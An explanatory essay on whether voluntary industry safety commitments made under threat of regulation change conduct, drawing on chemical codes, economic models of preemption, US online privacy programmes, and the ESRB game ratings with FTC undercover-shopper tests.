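# Whether Safety Measures Adopted Under Threat of Regulation Are Substantive or Cosmetic

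## What makes a voluntary safety measure real, and how that can be tested

The US Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied teenagers into shops to buy video games rated for players aged 17 and over. In 2003, 69% of them succeeded; when the commission repeated the test in 2012, 13% did. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that US chemical companies that signed their industry's environmental and safety code cut toxic emissions no faster than companies that did not sign.

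In both industries the firms wrote the rules themselves, and they had reason to fear that government would do it if they didn't. A *preemptive commitment* is a safety rule or promise that firms adopt so that government will not impose one, or will impose a weaker one. The *regulatory threat* behind it is the likelihood, as the firms see it, that a binding rule will follow if they do nothing. Chemical makers, film studios, nuclear operators and social networks have all made such commitments. So have frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, but their promises have a much shorter record.

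A *substantive* measure changes behaviour beyond what would have happened anyway. A *cosmetic* measure changes how firms look to outsiders without measurably changing what they do. A *durable* measure keeps its effect after public attention or the regulatory threat fades.

Arguments about these measures often confuse three questions: why firms adopted the measure, whether it changed their conduct, and whether the change lasted. Motive is a poor guide to effect. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes some schemes as apparent public relations and others as ineffective whatever their creators intended. But a retailer that trains its cashiers to ask for identification only because it fears legislation still keeps age-restricted games from fourteen-year-olds. Motive does bear on whether the change lasts, since a firm that acts only from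 fear of a law has less reason to continue once the threat has passed, but that prediction needs to be checked against the record.

### Why firms in one industry share a reputation

Outsiders rarely know which chemical plants are well run, so they judge the industry as a whole. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, treat this shared reputation as a commons, like a pasture that one user can spoil for the rest. For example, contaminated spinach hurt sales of every kind of packaged salad. When the US government could not tell which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up.

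Barnett and King also measured the effect by following the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before December 1984, when a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. In the five years after Bhopal, it lowered them by about 1.1%.

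Some dangerous industries have this problem more than others. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash counted only about seven US trade associations, out of thousands, that had written environmental codes for their members. Most represented industries such as chemicals, oil and paper, which sell largely to other manufacturers, so the public hears about their risks but rarely notices their benefits. Patients can see the benefits of medicines for themselves, and drug companies had no plans for a code, although a 1998 study had linked more than 100,000 US deaths a year to side effects.

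Spending on safety to improve an industry's shared reputation may be worthwhile if every firm does it, but not for a firm acting alone. In a hypothetical industry of ten equal firms, each firm that spends $3 million on safety raises the value of the shared reputation by $10 million, or $1 million per firm. If all ten spend, each gains $10 million, for a net gain of $7 million. A firm that drops out still gains $9 million from the other nine firms' spending and pays nothing. Every firm has the same incentive to drop out, and if all ten act on it, none spends anything. This is *free riding*, which means benefiting from an industry's shared reputation without paying for the conduct that earns it.

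But a dominant firm that captures half of each $10 million gets $5 million back for its $3 million, so it will spend the money regardless of what the others do. Real codes seem to depend on firms in roughly this position. King and Lenox found that larger and better-known companies, and those most concentrated in chemicals, were more likely to join. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data from the same industry and found evidence that firms took part more to sustain a generally useful institution than to obtain a benefit reserved for members.

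A free rider can stay outside the code, but a firm with a bad record may do better by joining. King and Lenox describe how a code can work as a "smoke screen" that makes members look alike from outside and lets a member cite its membership after an accident as evidence that it followed accepted practice. This protection is most useful to the firms most likely to need it, so a code that admits anyone tends to attract poor performers, a problem economists call *adverse selection*. *Moral hazard* is the temptation for a member to shirk its promises once it has that protection and nobody inspects its work. An association can counter adverse selection by screening applicants, and moral hazard by inspecting members and expelling those that fail. *Third-party certification*, a check of compliance by an auditor who is neither the firm nor its trade association, can help with both.

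Some scholars think a code can work without formal penalties, and King and Lenox set out these scholars' argument before testing it. The chief executive of a lagging company may feel embarrassed in front of rivals, even in private. Regular meetings spread methods that work, and the language of a code may gradually change what managers see as part of their job. These effects are plausible, but executives will only be embarrassed if others can see their company's record, and firms adopt a better method most readily when it also saves money.

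### Adopting the form without the practice

Shirking need not involve deceit. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt policies, departments and programmes because society expects them, and gain legitimacy by doing so even if the changes do not improve the work. Close inspection would expose any gap between these formal structures and the actual work, so organisations rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith". In the case of safety codes, this is called *symbolic adoption*, where a firm formally adopts a rule without following it in practice. King and Lenox note that firms may do this out of naivety as easily as calculation.

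Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. A company that sets up a safety committee that never meets has the first kind of gap. It has the second if the committee meets every month, reads every incident report and files its minutes while accidents continue at the old rate. They consider the second kind more common and more consequential. It is also harder to detect, because an auditor with a checklist will fail a committee that never meets but pass one that meets without reducing accidents.

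How easily a firm can comply with a rule without improving depends on whether the rule is an *input standard*, which prescribes procedures the firm must have, or an *outcome standard*, which prescribes results it must reach. The chemical industry's pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but named no amount. King and Lenox observe that a company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Outside verification may also cover only procedures. Nash describes a check, optional for chemical companies from 1994, that would confirm that a firm had a documented plan for transport accidents without testing whether the plan worked.

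Nash also ranks codes by trustworthiness. At the lowest level, firms only declare a commitment. At successively higher levels, they establish a policy, set targets, audit their performance, and publish the results. The US textile manufacturers' code ranked near the bottom because members only had to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental concerns. The chemical distributors' code required members to stop doing business with customers whose practices were inconsistent with it.

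Outcome standards are not always available. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure of performance because a firm has too few of them to show much about how well it is run. A plant can go ten years without an explosion through care or through luck. For such hazards, a rule about procedures may be the only rule that anyone can check in time, so it is important to have separate evidence that the procedures reduce the hazard.

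### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a trade association accurately reports that its members have cut emissions by 20% since signing its code, from 1,000 tonnes to 800. Over the same years, firms that never signed cut theirs by 25%, from 1,000 tonnes to 750. Newer equipment, more expensive raw materials or a change in the law may have reduced both totals, so we can't tell from the 20% cut whether the code had any effect. To measure that effect, an evaluation has to compare members' emissions with the *counterfactual*, the amount they would have emitted without the code. Nobody can observe that amount, so every evaluation has to estimate it from other evidence.

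Non-members are the obvious stand-in for what members would have done without the code, but the comparison can mislead. Firms chose whether to sign, and those that did may differ from the rest in ways that also affect emissions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that this *self-selection* can bias the result in either direction. Here, members would have emitted 50 tonnes less if they had matched non-members, which suggests that the code did harm. But if members run old plants and would have cut emissions by only 10% on their own, the code doubled their reduction, even though they trail the non-members. If they had already ordered cleaner equipment that would have delivered the whole 20% cut, the code did nothing.

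Real comparisons have the same weakness. EPOnline's *Study* (2008) reported research by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides covering more than 30,000 firms, in which companies outside voluntary environmental programmes performed 7.7% better than participants. That gap alone doesn't show whether the programmes made firms complacent or attracted firms that already were. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's chemical data, by contrast, pollution intensity fell by 11.8% a year among the code's members and 2.6% among non-members, but they found no reduction due to membership after correcting for self-selection.

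The simplest correction is a better comparison group. King and Lenox estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and product line, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared plants by how far their emissions differed from that estimate. This method accounts for differences that a researcher can measure, but not for unmeasured ones such as an energetic plant manager or a nervous board.

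*Before-and-after designs* compare each firm with itself, which removes any difference between firms that stays constant over time, measured or not. They work best with a comparison group. If members' annual cuts rise from 3% to 5% once a code begins, and non-members' rise from 4% to 6%, both groups have gained two points and the comparison shows no effect from the code. The method can mislead when a firm joins just after a disastrous spill, because the firm's next year will probably look better with or without the code. Comparing firms before and after joining also provides evidence only from those that join or leave during the period. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought that too few chemical plants had changed status for King and Lenox's version of this test to be precise.

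An *instrumental variable* is something that pushes a firm towards joining but has no other influence on the pollution under study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger illustrate the idea with Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may make membership more attractive to the company, and membership then covers Dow's plant in Louisiana too, although nobody in Louisiana has pressed for anything. A researcher can therefore compare plants whose sister plants are under pressure with plants whose sisters are not. Say that 60% of the plants with pressured sisters belong to the code, against 20% of the others, and that their pollution is 2% lower. A 40-point difference in membership has then produced a 2% difference in pollution, which puts the effect of membership itself at 2 ÷ 0.4, or a 5% cut. (The numbers are invented, and the actual study combined several instruments, but the logic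 is the same.)

The calculation assumes that pressure in New Jersey affects the Louisiana plant only through membership. If Dow's engineers carry a new filter design from one plant to the other, the method wrongly attributes the filter's effect to the code. Statistical tests can detect some invalid instruments but can't prove that an instrument is valid.

A deeper objection to all three methods is that a programme can also change firms that never joined it. *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2007) argues that know-how leaks to these firms, so even a successful programme may show no difference between participants and non-participants after its early phases. *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects* (Zhou, Bi and Segerson, 2020) likewise concludes that standard techniques misestimate a programme's impact when it also affects non-participants.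 In the invented example, non-members might have cut emissions by only 10% had they not copied a technique from the members' workshops. The other 15 percentage points of their cut would then be due to the code, but a simple comparison counts them against it. Matisoff (2015) adds that corrections for self-selection may remove the mechanisms through which programmes work, and that econometric methods miss changes in what companies regard as normal conduct.

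These critics are right that a null result does not prove a code useless, but their argument could be used to excuse any failure unless it comes with a prediction. One such prediction is that the whole industry will improve faster after the code begins, while similar industries without a code will not. King and Lenox found that the chemical industry as a whole improved faster after 1990 and that the acceleration was among non-members. They suggested, as one possible explanation, that the code had influenced those non-members. Other changes in those years, such as new regulation, could have produced the same pattern.

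This kind of test requires figures that firms must report whether or not they have signed a voluntary code. King and Lenox had such figures because US factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. In many industries, they wrote, an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible. They also had non-members to study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to adopt a code at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Researchers then have to test conduct directly, as the FTC did with its teenage shoppers, and repeat the test for long enough to learn whether the conduct lasts.

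## Why firms act before a law is passed, and whether this prevents the law

In March 1995 six of Wall Street's largest securities firms agreed to tighten their controls on the sale of derivatives, and the Wall Street Journal reported that they were trying to head off legal restrictions. Such a promise can prevent a law because laws rarely pass unless somebody campaigns for them, and campaigning is expensive. Supporters have to find each other, learn enough about the subject to argue with industry experts, and then lobby. An industry can therefore satisfy them with less than a law would give them, as long as the difference is worth less to them than the campaign would cost.

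In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett quote the Wall Street case, build a formal model of the idea and apply it to pollution. The Journal of Law and Economics published the paper in 2000.

### How much restraint is enough

The model has three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens then see that cut and decide whether to pay the cost of organising. If they organise, both sides lobby, and the government may require further cuts. In the last stage, firms make and sell their products under the resulting rules.

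Citizens who stay out of politics get the voluntary cut. Citizens who organise get that cut plus whatever the law adds, minus what they spend. They stay out when:

*value of voluntary cut ≥ value of total cut after a campaign − lobbying costs − organising costs*

Firms gain nothing by exceeding this threshold, so they offer the smallest cut that meets it, and only if that cut costs them less than fighting the campaign.

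Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, use a simpler version that a reader can work by hand. Let *M* be the value of the law to the public, *k* the cost of campaigning for it, *ρ* the probability that it passes once a campaign begins, and *V* the value of the voluntary restraint. A campaign brings *M* if the law passes and leaves *V* in place if it fails. Citizens therefore stay out when *V* ≥ *ρM* + (1 − *ρ*)*V* − *k*, which rearranges to:

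*V ≥ M − k/ρ*

Suppose a law is worth 100 to the public, and a campaign for it costs the public 30 and is certain to succeed. Firms can then prevent the campaign with voluntary restraint worth 70 to the public, because campaigning would also leave the public with 100 − 30 = 70. If campaigning costs 60, restraint worth 40 is enough. If it costs 100, firms need not do anything. Maxwell and colleagues call citizens in this position "blockaded". The model therefore predicts that voluntary measures will be weakest where the people at risk are numerous, scattered and poorly informed, because such people find it hardest to organise.

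Firms can also stop acting voluntarily when consumers can organise very easily. They then have to offer nearly everything the law would require, and they may prefer to risk the legislature's decision. For this reason Maxwell and colleagues doubt that governments should always subsidise consumer advocates.

Firms usually need less restraint to head off a law that is less likely to pass. If the law worth 100 has an even chance of passing, and a campaign still costs 30, the formula gives 100 − 30/0.5 = 40. But Lyon and Maxwell show that a stronger threat doesn't always produce more voluntary action. In the example below, a campaign costs only 5, and firms' costs rise with the square of their restraint, so half the restraint costs a quarter as much. Full compliance with the law costs them 100.

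| Chance that the law passes | Restraint needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that restraint to firms | Expected cost of doing nothing | What firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17 | 3 | 6 | Offer restraint |
| 50% | 90 | 81 | 50 | Wait |
| 95% | 95 | 90 | 95 | Offer restraint |

When a law has a 6% chance of passing, firms can prevent a campaign for it cheaply. At 95%, prevention is expensive but still worthwhile, because the law is almost certain to pass otherwise. In between, firms do better to risk the law than to pay to prevent the campaign. Lyon and Maxwell therefore suggest that an issue may see a burst of voluntary action early on, a quiet period as the threat grows, and a second burst when a law is close.

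Firms' uncertainty about campaigners can raise or lower their restraint. In one simulation by Lyon and Maxwell, restraint rose from 64% to 74% of the legal standard when firms were less sure how much it would cost an environmental group to organise, because they guarded against the possibility that the group's costs were low. In another simulation, where organising costs were low to begin with, greater uncertainty reduced restraint from 90% to 78%.

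Firms can prevent a law more easily if they can agree on a joint level of restraint. When they act separately, free riding reduces the restraint they offer, but not always to zero, because a firm will still contribute if its own share decides whether a campaign for the law begins. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition law should let firms coordinate on pollution limits.

### When preemption benefits the public

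Maxwell and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, firms and citizens are both better off if voluntary measures prevent a law than if firms do nothing and citizens fight for one. This holds even though the public gets less than the law would have given it.

The example with even odds shows why. Against an industry that has done nothing, a campaign is worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 to the public. Restraint worth 20 would not stop the campaign, because the public would keep that restraint even if the bill failed, making a campaign worth 50 + 10 − 30 = 30. Citizens stay out only once firms offer 40. The public then gets 40 instead of 20, and firms avoid an even chance of a much more expensive law. When the law is certain to pass, as in the first example, the public gets 70 either way and firms take the whole gain.

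The proof depends on two conditions. The first, a technical one, is that lobbying by one side must not greatly change how effective the other side's lobbying is. The second is that firms cannot reverse their restraint, for example because they have built it into their plants. Installing a pollution filter meets this condition much better than signing a voluntary code. Maxwell and colleagues note that restraint that firms can reverse has no strategic effect in the model.

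Even when everyone gains, the result may be far from what is best for society. Citizens outnumber firms, so they have more trouble getting each other to contribute to lobbying, and the law they win is weaker than the ideal one. Voluntary restraint may come closer to the ideal than that law would, or fall further short.

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, reach a less favourable result by letting the regulator settle with the firm for a *voluntary agreement*, a negotiated target that replaces a law. The European Commission made such agreements with European, Japanese and Korean car makers on carbon dioxide emissions. In the model, if the talks fail, the regulator seeks a law, which is more likely to pass the harder the regulator works for it.

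Suppose that the legal standard would cost a firm 100, and that the regulator would work hard enough to give it an 80% chance of passing. The firm expects to pay 80 if talks fail, so a tough negotiator can get an agreement that costs it 80. Now let the firm first clean up halfway on its own, at a cost of 25. A law would add less than before, so the regulator puts less effort into it and its chance falls to 20%. The firm's expected cost without an agreement is now 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 25 = 40, and the regulator can't get an agreement that costs more than that. By acting early, the firm has halved its bill and the public has got a weaker standard. (The figures are invented, but they follow the model's logic.)

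Fleckinger and Glachant find that early restraint always helps the public if the regulator and the firm cannot negotiate an agreement. The regulator could work as hard for the law as before and would still have the firm's partial clean-up if the bill failed. If they can negotiate, early restraint lowers welfare whenever it occurs, but it occurs only when the regulator is a strong negotiator. A firm facing a weak negotiator expects a lenient deal anyway, so it has no reason to act first.

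They found that banning such agreements would help the public where the regulator bargains badly and hurt it where the regulator bargains well. The harm from early restraint also depends on how the regulator influences the legislature. If the regulator can change only how strict a law is, not how likely it is to pass, early restraint leaves welfare unchanged.

These models differ on what officials can do, which varies from case to case. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, adds that governments may turn to voluntary agreements as a weak substitute when political opposition blocks an environmental tax. Comparing such an agreement with a tax or a strict law is misleading, because neither was available. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later model from the Review of Economic Studies that covers boycotts as well as laws, self-regulation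 saves administrative costs but causes delays.

### Whether firms respond to the threat

Maxwell and colleagues tested the prediction that firms restrain themselves more when the threat of regulation is greater. They studied releases of 17 toxic chemicals in US states from 1987 to 1992, when they say no regulation covered those chemicals. Total releases fell by 40% over the period. To compare states with different amounts of industry, they divided each state's releases by the value of goods shipped from the seven manufacturing industries that produced most of the releases.

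No data existed on how likely factory managers thought a law was, so the researchers used the number of members of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, per 1,000 residents as a proxy. A state with many members has voters who care about pollution and an organisation ready to lobby. The figure averaged 2.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 8.2. One additional member per 1,000 residents was associated with releases relative to shipments about 5% below the average. States with more members also cut their releases by more over the six years.

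Pollution could affect Sierra Club membership as well as the reverse, for instance if people who care about the environment move to cleaner states. Maxwell and colleagues therefore replaced actual membership with the membership predicted by a state's education level, voting record and other characteristics. A common weakness of this instrumental-variable method is that those characteristics may be related to pollution in other ways. States with more graduates, for example, may also have newer factories or stricter inspectors, which would lower pollution regardless of membership.

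The proxy for the threat of regulation could also reflect other pressures. Innes and Sam (2008) list several reasons besides preempting a law why a firm might voluntarily cut toxic releases: it may want fewer inspections, less legal liability, protection from boycotts, or stricter rules that hurt its rivals. Strong environmental groups make both boycotts and laws more likely. The result is therefore good evidence that firms respond to organised local pressure, but weaker evidence that they respond to the prospect of a law.

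The model also predicts that firms will show more restraint when information is easier to get, because people can then organise more easily. Releases fell sharply after compulsory reporting began in 1987, which fits the prediction, but there are no figures from before then, and releases may already have been falling. Releases relative to shipments converged in every state except Montana, where they did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that Montanans were still blockaded, and point to the Anaconda Copper company's long domination of the state, but a single state is weak evidence.

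### Whether modest action reduces demand for a law

The study of toxic releases could not show whether the cuts prevented any laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) studied this question in experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules. The researchers asked people how strongly they supported a strict measure, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary programme by the companies concerned and asked again.

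The programmes varied in how much recycled material companies would use in their plastic containers (30% or 70%) and in how many of the industry's companies took part (half or all). Even modest programmes lowered support for the strict rule in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company joined.

In simulations reported by Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies took no voluntary action, 16% when the whole industry adopted a shallow programme, and 4% when it adopted a deep one. A shallow programme could therefore give an industry about four-fifths of the political benefit of a deep one (52 of 64 percentage points) with less than half the recycled material.

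The people in the experiments paid more attention to how many companies took part than to what the companies did, which is a problem for the argument that preemption makes everyone better off. In the formal models, citizens give up a law only when the restraint is worth enough to them, so an offer of little restraint should fail. If real voters and officials respond as the participants did, an industry can prevent a law worth 100 with restraint worth far less than 70. Malhotra concludes that industry-wide "greenwashing" may be effective, and that outside bodies may need to audit what companies do and tell the public.

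Stated support in an experiment may not predict a vote in a legislature, and the 68% and 16% figures come from simulated contests, not real bills. Real campaigns also last for months, which gives opponents time to attack a shallow programme and journalists time to check whether companies are keeping to it. The experiments show how a modest commitment could weaken demand for a law, but not how often one has stopped a law from passing.

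### When the threat recedes

By the same formula, the required restraint falls as a law becomes less likely. If the law is worth 100 and a campaign costs 30, the required restraint is 70 when passage is certain. If the chance of passage drops to 30%, it is 100 − 30/0.3 = 0. Firms that have installed new equipment will probably keep using it, but those that have only joined a programme can leave.

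Lily Hsueh's *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action*, published in The Regulatory Review, summarises her study of large companies before and after a threat of regulation arose. In June 2014 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed the Clean Power Plan, a set of limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Hsueh followed the world's 500 largest companies from 2011 to 2015, using the scores out of 100 that the Carbon Disclosure Project gave them for reporting on their emissions and climate policies. US and foreign companies scored about the same until 2013, but US companies scored higher in 2014.

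Companies with an executive responsible for climate change responded most. Among companies that disclosed anything, the plan was associated with scores about 14 points higher in those with such an executive than in those without one. This fits the idea that firms act early when doing so is cheap. However, the difference appeared regardless of a company's home country, which is hard to explain if the threat was purely American. The scores measure disclosure, and a company can report its emissions fully without reducing them.

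Legal challenges and a change of administration kept the Clean Power Plan from taking effect. Hsueh expected that the weaker replacement the Trump administration proposed in 2018 would discourage voluntary action. Her data end in 2015, so they cannot show whether companies kept disclosing after the threat had gone.

Online privacy in the United States has a longer record. Congress and federal agencies paid close attention to it from about 1996 to 2000, then turned to other matters, especially after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *The Need for Privacy Protections*, Swire (2012), the chief privacy adviser in the White House budget office from 1999, told a Senate committee what became of the industry's programmes. The testimony drew on a list of five prominent programmes compiled by the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group.

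All five self-regulation efforts shrank or disappeared. The Individual Reference Services Group, for companies that sell information about individuals, started in 1997 and closed in 2001. The Privacy Leadership Initiative planned to spend $30 million to $40 million promoting self-regulation and lasted about two years. The Online Privacy Alliance, very visible from 1998 to 2000, showed no activity after 2001. BBBOnline, which checked companies' privacy practices and awarded a seal, attracted several hundred participants but stopped taking applications in 2007. The Network Advertising Initiative, which covered advertisers that track people across websites, had only two members left by 2002 and did not update its standards until 2008, when the Federal Trade Commission took an interest again.

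The timing fits Swire's view that these programmes faded because the threat of regulation faded, but he also reports other explanations. A senior person at the Network Advertising Initiative blamed the collapse of the online advertising market after the dot-com crash. Someone familiar with BBBOnline said its business model didn't work. A lawyer for the Individual Reference Services Group said a new financial privacy law had made it unnecessary, though the law did not directly cover most of its members' activities. The advocacy group had also chosen these five programmes as examples of failure. The revival of the advertising programme in 2008 is the best evidence for Swire's view, because the crash can't explain why its standards began to change again just as the regulator's interest returned.

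Some voluntary practices lasted. The share of commercial websites with a privacy policy rose from 12% to 90% within three years, without legislation, and most sites kept their policies through the following decade. A 2003 California law required companies that target consumers in the state to have one, and the Federal Trade Commission could take action against a company that broke its own policy. Responsible e-mail marketers let people unsubscribe before Congress required it in 2003. Thousands of companies joined Safe Harbor, a scheme set up in 2000 for transferring personal data from Europe, and certified their compliance to the US Commerce Department. The scheme lasted until the EU's highest court struck it down in 2015.

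Swire calls these cases *co-regulation*, in which industry writes or signs a code and public law gives it weight or provides for audits of it. These arrangements outlasted the purely private programmes, but that does not show that they protected privacy, and Swire concedes that the quality of privacy policies is "variable and often low".

By 2012 political attention had renewed the threat of regulation, and advertisers quickly promised to respect a "Do Not Track" setting in web browsers. Swire read the rules behind the promise and found exceptions for market research and product development so broad that he could not identify any limit on what companies could collect under them. Companies could also keep the data indefinitely and combine it with information that identified the user.

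TechFreedom, a US technology-policy group, objected to any use of regulatory threats to influence companies. It argued that officials who use extra-legal pressure to steer an industry escape the checks on ordinary lawmaking, and that powerful companies can use the resulting rules for their own benefit. The danger is greatest when an official can threaten a law that no legislature has debated and then accept a private promise instead.

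## Age ratings for films and video games

On February 3, 1994, US Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to create a government rating system for video games, starting with a five-member commission appointed by the president. The sponsors said they would drop the bill if the industry rated its own games to their satisfaction. The industry founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), new console games carried its age labels by Christmas, and Congress never passed the bill. Between 2000 and 2012, the FTC tested eight times whether shops acted on the labels, so the scheme's results are much better documented than those of most preemptive commitments.

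### How rival companies agreed on one system

Much of the senators' alarm concerned Mortal Kombat, a fighting game that reached home consoles in September 1993. Nintendo had the red blood removed from the version for its console. Sega kept the blood and put its own age rating on the box. In *Prologue and Part 1* of an oral history on the ESRB's website, Harris (2019) quotes Tom Kalinske, then head of Sega's American business, as recalling that Sega's version outsold Nintendo's by about five to one. Nintendo had learned that it could lose sales by showing restraint when a competitor did not.

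Sega urged Nintendo to adopt its ratings, but Nintendo refused to use a system that its rival had created. The two companies agreed in principle on a common system only just before a Senate hearing on December 9, 1993. The Digital Antiquarian's *The Ratings Game, Part 3*, a history of the episode, describes the industry meeting that followed in January as mostly shouting. Many publishers wanted to call the senators' bluff because they doubted that a law on game content would survive a constitutional challenge.

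Five console makers and two large publishers then met separately and set a deadline of October 31, 1994, after which every game shipped would carry a rating. They could promise this because publishers need a licence from a console's maker to release games for it. If the makers refused unrated games, no publisher could sell to console owners without joining the scheme. Lieberman praised the plan at a hearing in July, and Supermarket News reported that the senators would drop their proposals once the ratings were in use.

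Computer games had no such gatekeeper, since anyone could write and sell a program for a PC. Their publishers backed a rival body, the Recreational Software Advisory Council, which let companies rate their own games by filling in a questionnaire and did not recommend ages. It gave DOOM, a notoriously bloody shooting game, three out of four for violence because the monsters were trying to kill the player. The senators criticised this scheme, but they were satisfied with the ESRB and held no more hearings, which took the pressure off the council too. Over the next five years the council never came close to covering all computer games, as The Digital Antiquarian recounts, and many went on sale with no guidance. Both schemes arose from the same threat in the same year, so the console makers' licensing power is the most likely reason that only the ESRB covered its market.

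The ESRB had older American models to choose from. The Comics Code, which comic-book publishers adopted in 1954 after Senate hearings on comics and juvenile delinquency, banned certain subjects and images. Hollywood had a similar list of prohibitions until 1968, when it switched to ratings that allowed nearly any content but advised or restricted audiences by age. The ESRB followed the film ratings closely. Its M (Mature) rating, for ages 17 and over, corresponds to the film industry's R, which admits people under 17 only with an adult.

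### From submission to shop shelf

To get a rating for a boxed game, a publisher fills in a questionnaire about violence, sex, language, drugs and gambling, and sends the ESRB a video with the most extreme examples of each. At least three raters, all adults with no ties to the industry, watch the video. They need not play games themselves. If a majority agree, the ESRB issues an age category for the front of the box and short descriptions of the content, such as "Blood and Gore", for the back. The publisher can appeal the rating, or change the game and submit it again. In *Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance* (2006), Vance told a House subcommittee that 12% of the 1,133 ratings assigned in 2005 were M.

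The raters generally don't play the game, which may last 50 hours and is often unfinished when they see it. The rating therefore depends on the publisher's honesty. To protect against omissions, the ESRB requires full disclosure in its contract with the publisher and has testers play some games after release. It can fine a publisher, order it to relabel or recall a game, or stop rating its products. The last penalty is severe because all the console makers and most large US retailers refuse unrated games. The film board has fewer sanctions available. According to Kotaku's *How Game and Movie Ratings Work*, its sanctions include taking away a film's rating, while game publishers also face fines under contract.

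In June 2005, hobbyists posted a program called "Hot Coffee" for Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas, one of the best-selling games of the time, two days after the PC version went on sale (FTC, 2006). The program unlocked an interactive sex scene that the developer had disabled but left on the disc. The ESRB had rated the game M without knowing about the scene.

The board investigated and, within about a month, re-rated the game "Adults Only". Many national retailers pulled it from their shelves. The publisher, Take-Two, agreed to relabel or recall its stock and put the cost of returned copies at $24.5 million, according to the FTC. From July 2005 the ESRB required publishers to disclose locked content as well, and in 2006 it raised its maximum fine to $1 million. The FTC also charged Take-Two and the developer, Rockstar, with deceiving consumers about what the rating covered. Under the settlement,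 they could face civil penalties of up to $11,000 for each further violation. The government could therefore help enforce a private rating system, because misleading consumers about a rating could break federal law.

Vance has called the episode proof that the system worked. It clearly worked as a punishment, but hobbyists found the scene, not the ESRB's testers, and Vance told Congress that no rating system could have discovered it before release. The shops also did more damage than any fine could have. Take-Two's costs were more than 24 times the new maximum fine, which the ESRB had still never imposed when Vance spoke to Axios for *Video game ratings chief reflects on her wild, 20-year ride* (2022).

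### What the undercover shoppers found

None of these penalties applied to cashiers, and the ESRB had no authority to stop a shop from selling an M-rated game to a child. For the ESRB's first six years, no federal test measured how often shops did so. The FTC began testing this in 2000 with undercover shoppers aged 13 to 16. In the test that ran from October 2005 to January 2006, they visited 406 shops in 43 states. They also noted whether the shop displayed ratings information and whether the cashier asked their age.

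In 2000, 85% of them were able to buy the game. The figure fell to 78% in 2001, 69% in 2003 and 42% in 2005–06. It was 20% in both 2008 and 2009, then 13% in the winter of 2010–11 and again in the spring of 2012.

A change in the sample accounts for some of this decline. According to the FTC, about a quarter of the shops in the 2005–06 test were local or regional sellers, which sold to 63% of the teenagers, compared with 35% at national chains. The 2010–11 results come from six national chains, so they don't show how often local or regional sellers sold to teenagers. Among national chains, the rate still fell sharply, from 35% to 13%.

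Teenagers may also have found it harder to buy games because shops were becoming stricter in general. The FTC sent similar teenagers to buy cinema tickets, DVDs and music, and their results provide a rough comparison.

| Share of 13- to 16-year-olds able to buy | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated video games | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| R-rated cinema tickets | 28% | 33% | 24% |
| R-rated DVDs | 54% | 38% | 30% |
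| CDs with an explicit-lyrics label | 72% | 64% | 47% |

Every industry improved over these three years, so general pressure probably contributed. But games had the best record throughout, although Harris (2020) reports in *Part 4* of the oral history that they had the worst in 2000.

In FTC tests in the winter of 2010–11, Target sold teenagers M-rated games in 8% of 36 attempts, R-rated DVDs in 61% of 41 and explicit CDs in 77% of 44. Target's general attitude to selling to children can't explain a gap that wide, so the chain must have treated games differently. The game industry had spent several years persuading retailers to do that.

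### Why shops improved so late

The labels appeared in 1994, and most shops still ignored them in 2000. One reason is that the senators had asked for information for parents, which the industry supplied, while refusing sales was up to the shops. Another is that the pressure had gone. A Nintendo executive told Harris that the government's interest "slowly sort of just ebbed away" once the ratings existed. That interest returned after the 1999 school shooting at Columbine, whose perpetrators were fans of DOOM, and the FTC published its first shopper results the following year. Vance, who took over the ESRB in 2002, remembers those results as a wake-up call.

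Vance gives most of the credit for the improvement to the ESRB Retail Council, a group of large chains that promised to enforce the ratings. According to Vance in GamesIndustry.biz's *The ESRB*, the council hired the firm that ran the FTC's tests and sent teenagers into 100 branches of each chain. The ESRB gave the chains their results and used them to improve staff training. The chains also programmed their tills to prompt cashiers to check identification for M-rated games. The audits seem to have been honest, even though companies that audit themselves have an incentive to find good results. One audit in November 2007 found 76% compliance, according to Kotaku, and the FTC's own test the next year found 80%.

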